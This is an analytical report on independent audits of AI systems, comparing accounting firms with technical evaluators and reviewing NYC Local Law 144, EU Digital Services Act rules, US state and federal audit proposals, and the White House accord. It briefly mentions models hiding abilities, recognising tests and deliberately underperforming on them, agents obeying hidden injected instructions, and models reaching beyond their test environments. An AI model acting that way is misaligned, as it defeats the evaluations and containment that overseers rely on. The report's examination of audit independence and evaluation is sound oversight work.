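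Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* argues that accountants have the credibility and skills to deal with AI's "trust problem". A joint paper by the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart makes a similar argument, according to National Law Review's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI*. Both organisations represent people who would sell AI audits, but the profession does have advantages. Accountants already work under rules on independence, evidence and record-keeping, and can lose their licences for breaking them.

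Accounting firms' main weakness as AI auditors is their limited skill in testing AI. When the big firms audited online platforms under EU law, they could check procedures but had trouble assessing the algorithms. Audits against the AIUC-1 standard avoid this problem because, according to Zeltser, AIUC does the technical testing while the auditor collects evidence and writes the report. Schellman, an accounting firm that specialises in technology, became the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor in February 2026, and BDO, Grant Thornton and Sensiba have also moved into this work. This arrangement lets an accounting firm sell an AI audit without being able to test the AI, but its signature adds little to the technical findings unless somebody at the firm knows enough to challenge AIUC's results.

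Technical evaluators have the opposite problem. METR, Apollo and Transluce know better than all but a few accountants how a model might hide an ability or recognise a test. They have also begun to write professional rules, including AEF-1. An evaluation group can adopt a conflict-of-interest policy within weeks, much faster than an accounting firm can build a team of experts. But creating an outside body that can read the group's files and punish it for breaking the policy takes far longer.

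The best choice of auditor depends on the claim. An accountant is well placed to find out whether a release committee met and saw the full results, but a technical evaluator is the better choice for finding out whether the chatbot deliberately did badly on a test. An AAL-2 audit involves both questions, so it will usually need both kinds of people. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole conclusion. This is better than issuing two separate reports, because someone has to notice when the technical findings contradict the paperwork. For example, if the committee's minutes record that the filter passed every test, but the testers break it in an afternoon, the lead auditor has to find out what the committee saw.

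### Do early standards reward paperwork?

Brundage and colleagues worry that AI auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". Documents are easier to check than behaviour, and a company can prepare them in advance. If buyers ask only whether a supplier has a certificate, the supplier has little reason to pay for a more thorough audit, and auditors competing for its business have a reason to offer a quick and undemanding one.

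SOC 2 is a useful warning for AI audits because the credibility of its reports is already in question. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* describes software companies that steer clients towards a network of accounting firms, where a few examiners may sign large numbers of reports. Terry O'Brien of Schellman told the magazine that any five reports from such a firm can be "exactly the same, with a different client logo". Schellman competes with cheaper firms, so O'Brien has a reason to criticise them. But the AICPA's own board for reviewing accountants' work has also issued guidance on quality risks in SOC 2 examinations, the magazine reports.

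The same article warns that a poor report can also harm the client by leaving it unaware of its own gaps. A developer that pays for a templated report, for example, may believe that somebody has checked its filter.

AIUC-1's quarterly attacks partly address this problem, since a document can't stop an agent from obeying a hidden instruction. But tests can become routine too. The international network warns that automated grading can push evaluators towards measuring what software can score easily rather than what they most want to know. A developer could also train its model to pass a familiar set of attacks without making it much safer against new ones. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria from this kind of gaming, which means keeping some test questions secret from the company. However, secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the questions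 were any good.

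## What the law and public commitments count as an independent audit

A company can usually choose whether to seek an AIUC-1 certificate or an AAL-1 audit. When a law requires an audit, lawmakers must decide who may carry it out, what the auditor checks and what happens to a company that refuses. Laws in New York City and the European Union have been in force long enough to have a track record. The rules for leading AI developers are much newer, and some are only drafts or promises.

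### New York City's definition of an independent auditor

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring or promotion tools to commission a bias audit every year. They must publish a summary of the audit on their websites and tell applicants about the tool.

The city's rules define an independent auditor as a person or group capable of objective and impartial judgement on everything within the audit's scope. They exclude anyone who:

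- has been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool;
- works for the employer or the tool's vendor at any point during the audit;
- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either company during the audit.

The second and third limits apply only during the audit, so they don't cover recent jobs or discussions about future ones. AEF-1's employment question has the same gap. The rules don't require auditors to have a licence or any particular training, and the company being audited can choose and pay the auditor.

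The rules also let the auditor, or some future standards body, decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. Access is especially difficult because the law places its duties on employers, most of whom rent their software. Neither the employer nor its auditor can usually see the vendor's code or training data.

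### 391 employers and 18 audit reports

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked how many employers were following the law about five months after it took effect. For the study, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports (about 5% of the sample) and 13 notices to applicants (about 3%).

These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers rent the same software. One gives the score 40% of the weight in each decision and the interview 35%, while the other gives the score 35% and the interview 40%. Only the first needs an audit, and outsiders can't see the weights. An employer without a published report might also have no such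 software, be waiting for an auditor, or have put the report somewhere hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning outsiders can confirm that some employers comply but can't show that the others don't.

Employers also have good reasons not to publish their audit results. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation lasting a year could cost at most $547,500. Enforcement depended on complaints, and Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints. If an employer thinks it has a 2% chance of paying the maximum, the expected cost is about $11,000. But publishing evidence of unequal treatment could help someone bring a discrimination case worth far more than the fine. The law requires employers to publish results whether they are good or bad, but it sets no pass mark, so an employer can comply even if its result is terrible.

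### What the published audits measured

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every report they could find up to November 2024. The 44 reports contained 116 audits by 11 auditors. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team published its data and code so that others could check the work.

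In the later study, 53% of the audits included at least one group whose selection or scoring rate was less than four-fifths of the comparison group's. In the earlier study, 96% of the ratios were above that threshold. The results differ partly because an audit needs only one low ratio to count towards the 53%, and the earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each. The later study also covered many more audits.

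A larger problem was missing data, since many applicants don't state their race or sex. Of the audits, 83% reported such gaps. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far they could change the results. If *x* applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

selected ÷ (applied + *x*) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + *x*) ÷ (applied + *x*)

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would fall to 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio to 0.6. If they were all women and the tool selected them all, the ratio would be about 1.27. An auditor who reports 0.9 has calculated the ratio correctly from the known data, but the true ratio could be on either side of the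 threshold.

On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below four-fifths. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%. Both percentages show how little a ratio may prove when the auditor doesn't know who applied, but neither is an estimate of how many tools discriminate.

Auditors can also combine data from several employers, so an employer may publish an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. When there isn't enough real data, the rules allow "test data", which about 16% of the reports used. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which can't show how the tool treats people.

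One auditor gave tools a "pass" even where demographic data was missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had given a "fail". This doesn't prove the auditor was biased, because employers may have kept failed audits private.

Three auditors, Holistic AI (20%), DCI Consulting (20%) and BABL AI (16%), produced more than half of the reports. Gerchick and colleagues found that several employers or auditors had replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address, and they could find a matching 2024 report for only 13 of the 25 from 2023. They recommend that future laws stop employers from overwriting old reports, create a central public archive and require a standard format.

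### The city's own checks

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how New York City enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and checked compliance. According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, the city's consumer and worker protection department examined 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance.

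The comptroller's announcement, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, adds that the department had trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the review covered July 2023 to June 2025, roughly the law's first two years. The city has since promised more active enforcement, which could benefit DCI Consulting, a leading auditor under the law.

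In the comptroller's review, as in the Gujarat re-checks, a second team examined the same subjects and found far more. But the New York team was checking the regulator rather than the auditors, and nobody has systematically repeated the bias audits themselves.

The Center for Democracy and Technology cites the law as an example of audit rules too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how hiring software and other algorithmic tools affect employees.

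### The Digital Services Act: stricter limits on ties

The European Union chose a stricter definition for a different industry. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor must have proven expertise, objectivity and professional ethics, and faces three specific limits:

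- **Other services.** The auditor can't have sold the platform non-audit services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
- **Tenure.** The auditor can't audit the same platform under the act for more than ten consecutive years.
- **Fees.** The auditor can't accept a fee that depends on the result.

HireVue expected to keep working with ORCAA on product improvements after its audit. Under a limit on other services like the one in Article 37, ORCAA would have had to choose between that work and another audit. The fee rule removes the most direct incentive to favor the platform, but an auditor on a fixed fee may still hope to be hired again next year. The ten-year limit is generous compared with the rule in Gujarat, where factories had to change auditors after three years and false reports were still common.

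The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, and answer the auditor's questions. The auditor then gives a "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" opinion. If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor must recommend changes, and the platform has a month to say how it will carry them out or why it won't. Auditors reach a separate conclusion on each obligation, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so readers have to look at the individual conclusions to see whether the platform missed one obligation or many. An auditor who can't examine something, or can't reach an opinion, must explain why.

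Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. Shea Brown said the large accounting firms struggled to judge algorithms, and strict rules on auditors' ties to platforms did not solve that problem. Even an auditor with no stake in a platform's success needs to know what counts as adequate protection against harms such as harm to elections.

New York City's law specifies exactly which ratios auditors must calculate, so two auditors with the same data should get similar numbers, but it doesn't require them to judge whether the hiring process is fair. The EU's rules require auditors to judge much more important things, but the criteria leave far more room for disagreement.

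### Illinois requires an audit, while California and New York require disclosure

Illinois is the first US state to require audits of leading AI developers. Its law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires developers to commission yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that the law also sets rules for record-keeping, access for auditors and publication of results. The group favors the law and offered input on the bill.

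The law requires a developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Auditors can use the framework as criteria, but if the developer promises only to "consider" risks, nearly any conduct will comply.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires developers to publish frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York State's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that they will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Neither law requires an independent audit. In the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, such an audit could have established which safeguards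 the company had in place, which outsiders could not do.

Other states are working on rules for who may be an auditor. The Transparency Coalition lists two California measures among this year's new laws. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups to set standards for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how the state could license independent verification organisations, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

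A register would let buyers see who is in the business, but being listed is weak evidence of skill unless someone tests for it. The ban also gives the definition of "AI audit" new importance. A university group that sends a chatbot 600 requests and publishes the refusal rate might have to register if California reads the term broadly, while a narrow reading could let a company hire an unregistered firm and call the work an "evaluation".

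### Europe plans to score evaluators

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with evaluations rather than audits. Signatories whose models could pose systemic risks commit to having qualified independent outsiders evaluate those models, as well as doing their own tests. A signatory doesn't need an outside evaluation if its model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process. Nor does it need one if it looked early enough and could not find a qualified evaluator, though it then has to take the extra uncertainty into account.

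The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a developer some reason to define "qualified" strictly and put little effort into searching. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these developers, therefore needs to judge for itself who qualifies. It is developing a system to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The office presented its proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026, and in October it published a report on the discussion.

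To be qualified, evaluators should know the field in which the risk arises and be able to test for it. To be independent, they should be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". Operational influence could include relying on the developer for computing or access. The participants gave mostly positive feedback but asked for clarification, including on how the office would score financial and management independence. The office says its views may change as the field develops.

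A score can distinguish an evaluator with one small grant from one that depends on a developer's fees, whereas a simple ban treats all evaluators on the same side of its cutoff alike. But a single total could hide a serious weakness in one area. If the office marked expertise and independence out of ten and averaged them, an evaluator with 9 for expertise and 3 for independence would get the same 6 as one with 6 for both. A minimum mark on each would prevent a highly skilled but dependent evaluator from qualifying on expertise alone.

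The Commission chose the participants partly for their experience evaluating such models, so many of them may later be scored themselves. They know better than most officials what good work requires, but they also have an interest in where the pass mark is set.

### A federal licence for auditors

The most detailed US proposal is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft from June 2026 by two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would require developers that make the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed independent verification organisation, or IVO. The first audit would be due within a year of the act becoming law. One passage says later audits would normally take place every six months, but another implies every twelve.

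The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would issue the licences. An applicant would have to disclose its funding, check its own staff and leadership for conflicts of interest, and submit a plan setting out its tests and methods. The auditor would write its own criteria, but the center's director would have to find the plan adequate before any developer could hire the auditor. This is a sensible way to keep auditors from writing criteria their clients can easily meet, provided the center has staff who can judge the plans.

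The draft requires auditors to be independent of "the artificial intelligence industry", which is much broader than independence from the developer they audit. A strict reading could rule out Goodfire, in which Anthropic invested, even as an auditor of OpenAI. It might also exclude Accenture, a major user and promoter of AI products. METR takes no fees from developers but accepts free use of their models. The draft leaves the detailed rules on conflicts to later regulations, and if those were too strict, hardly any auditors might qualify for a license.

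A developer would have to give licensed auditors unredacted records and access to its systems and staff, and could impose only security and confidentiality limits "narrowly tailored" to protect its secrets. The lead auditor would sign a statement that the report left out nothing material and that the auditing organisation had no conflicts of interest. If new information invalidated an earlier finding, the auditor would have seven days to tell the center. This rule is similar to the proposal by Brundage and colleagues that findings should lapse when their assumptions fail.

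The standard may be the hardest part to apply. The auditor would assess whether the developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels" of risk, which the draft defines as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $5 billion, and one auditor thinks it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million, so the model passes. A second auditor puts the chance at 1 in 100, which makes the expected loss $10 billion, so the same model fails. Nobody has a reliable way to choose between those probabilities, so the test would be unlikely to meet accountants' requirement that different practitioners reach reasonably consistent results.

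The reports would go to the center and to any state attorneys general who asked for them, and would be exempt from freedom of information requests, so the public would learn little from them. That makes candid reports easier to write, but the hospital and the insurer that depend on the chatbot would have to trust the government to act on the reports. A developer that refused to hire an auditor, or to give it access, could be fined up to $1 million a day.

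Auditors, by contrast, would be almost immune from lawsuits if a model they had audited caused a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, organisations might be reluctant to accept the work, since one disaster could cost more than they would ever earn. But the protection would also cover careless auditors, whose main risk would be losing their licence. The center would have to revoke it if, for example, it found that models they had verified did not meet the standard.

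### Anthropic's draft would not license evaluators

Anthropic had also been circulating a confidential bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. The bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), it would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic, which had an interest in the terms because the bill would have applied to it, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

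The arguments against early accreditation also apply to licensing, and a new agency could take years to approve its first auditors. But without licensing, something else has to stop a developer from hiring whoever is easiest to satisfy. A law could prohibit specific ties, as Article 37 does, or let a public body choose the evaluator.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The new name reflects an order Trump signed the same day, telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy leading models:

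1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

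The outside examiner reports to directors, not only to the managers whose work is being examined. This design is familiar in banks and other large companies, and it is a good one in principle. The accord also asks companies to prevent their models from hacking into other systems, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in which models had reached beyond their test environments.

The accord creates no regulatory duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism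 and police yourselves." The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

On 3 December the White House announced dates, which Stan notes the accord itself had not set. By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

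Oddly, the companies must hire auditors a month before they have to finish the standards the auditors would presumably use. An auditor hired early could point out that a draft standard is too vague to check, but one who helps write the standard creates a self-review threat.

The auditor's task is also unclear. Under the accord, the external examiner assesses whether the company's controls work. The December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, commits the companies to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". If "monitor" applies only to the internal team, the auditor's task is still the one in the accord. If it also applies to the auditor, the auditor would be running one of the controls it is supposed to examine.

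### The missing definitions

The accord doesn't define who can be an auditor or what independence means. Desai argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of "vastly different levels of rigor and objectivity", and their customers might not be able to tell them apart. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial ties before they begin, use defined criteria and accept independent checks on their own work, but also warns against making audits so expensive that smaller developers can't afford them.

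Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI assurance. That hardly affects the criticism, since anyone can check the two-page accord for a definition, but it matters more for the remedy. An assurance firm will naturally see accreditation and professional review as good signs of quality, while a research group might care more about access and the right to publish. Desai acknowledges that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different strengths, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

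Defenders of the accord can argue that a loose promise is better than none, and that strict definitions might have kept some companies from signing. Loose terms also let companies try different arrangements before a law fixes one of them. This is a fair argument for a first year. It would be more convincing if companies had to publish which auditors they hired, on what terms, and what other business they had with them, because outsiders could then compare the results.

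A signatory that announced an audit and never had one might still face legal action under US consumer-protection law. It would be much harder to prove that a company lied when it called its auditor "independent", because the accord doesn't define the word.

### The rules compared

The table covers two laws in force, as well as the EU code, the federal discussion draft and the accord. The code is voluntary, but the underlying AI Act is binding.

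| Rule | Who qualifies | Barred ties | Criteria | Access | Publication | Penalty for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Anyone capable of impartial judgement | Work on the tool; a job or financial interest at the employer or vendor during the audit | Set ratios, with no pass mark | Largely left to the auditor to arrange | Summary on the employer's website | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day |
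| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Organisations with proven expertise and objectivity | Related services within 12 months; over ten years as auditor; fees that depend on the result | The act's obligations | All relevant data and premises | Report within three months, with redactions | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU code of practice | Evaluators with expertise in the risk and in testing | Managerial, financial or operational influence by the developer | Systemic risk, with no single pass mark | Enough to evaluate the model properly | Mainly to the AI Office, with some public summaries | AI Act fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
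| Federal discussion draft | Organisations with a federal licence | Ties that compromise independence from the AI industry | The developer's framework, and whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Unredacted records, staff and systems | To the government only | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| White House accord | Not defined | Not defined | Whether the company's controls work | Left to the company | To a board committee | None |

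Suppose an accounting firm advised the chatbot developer on its release rules eight months ago and now wants to audit how well they work. A rule like Article 37 would bar the firm because it sold the developer related services within the past year. A rule like New York City's might not, since the firm could argue that it had helped with the developer's procedures and not with the chatbot. The federal draft would leave the question to regulations not yet written. Under the accord, the developer could hire the firm before 31 December and say it had kept its commitment.

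An evaluator who is discussing a job with the developer would be harder to exclude. None of the specific bans in the table mentions job talks. The EU's general rule against conflicts of interest could cover them, as could a federal regulation, but only if the evaluator or the developer disclosed the talks.
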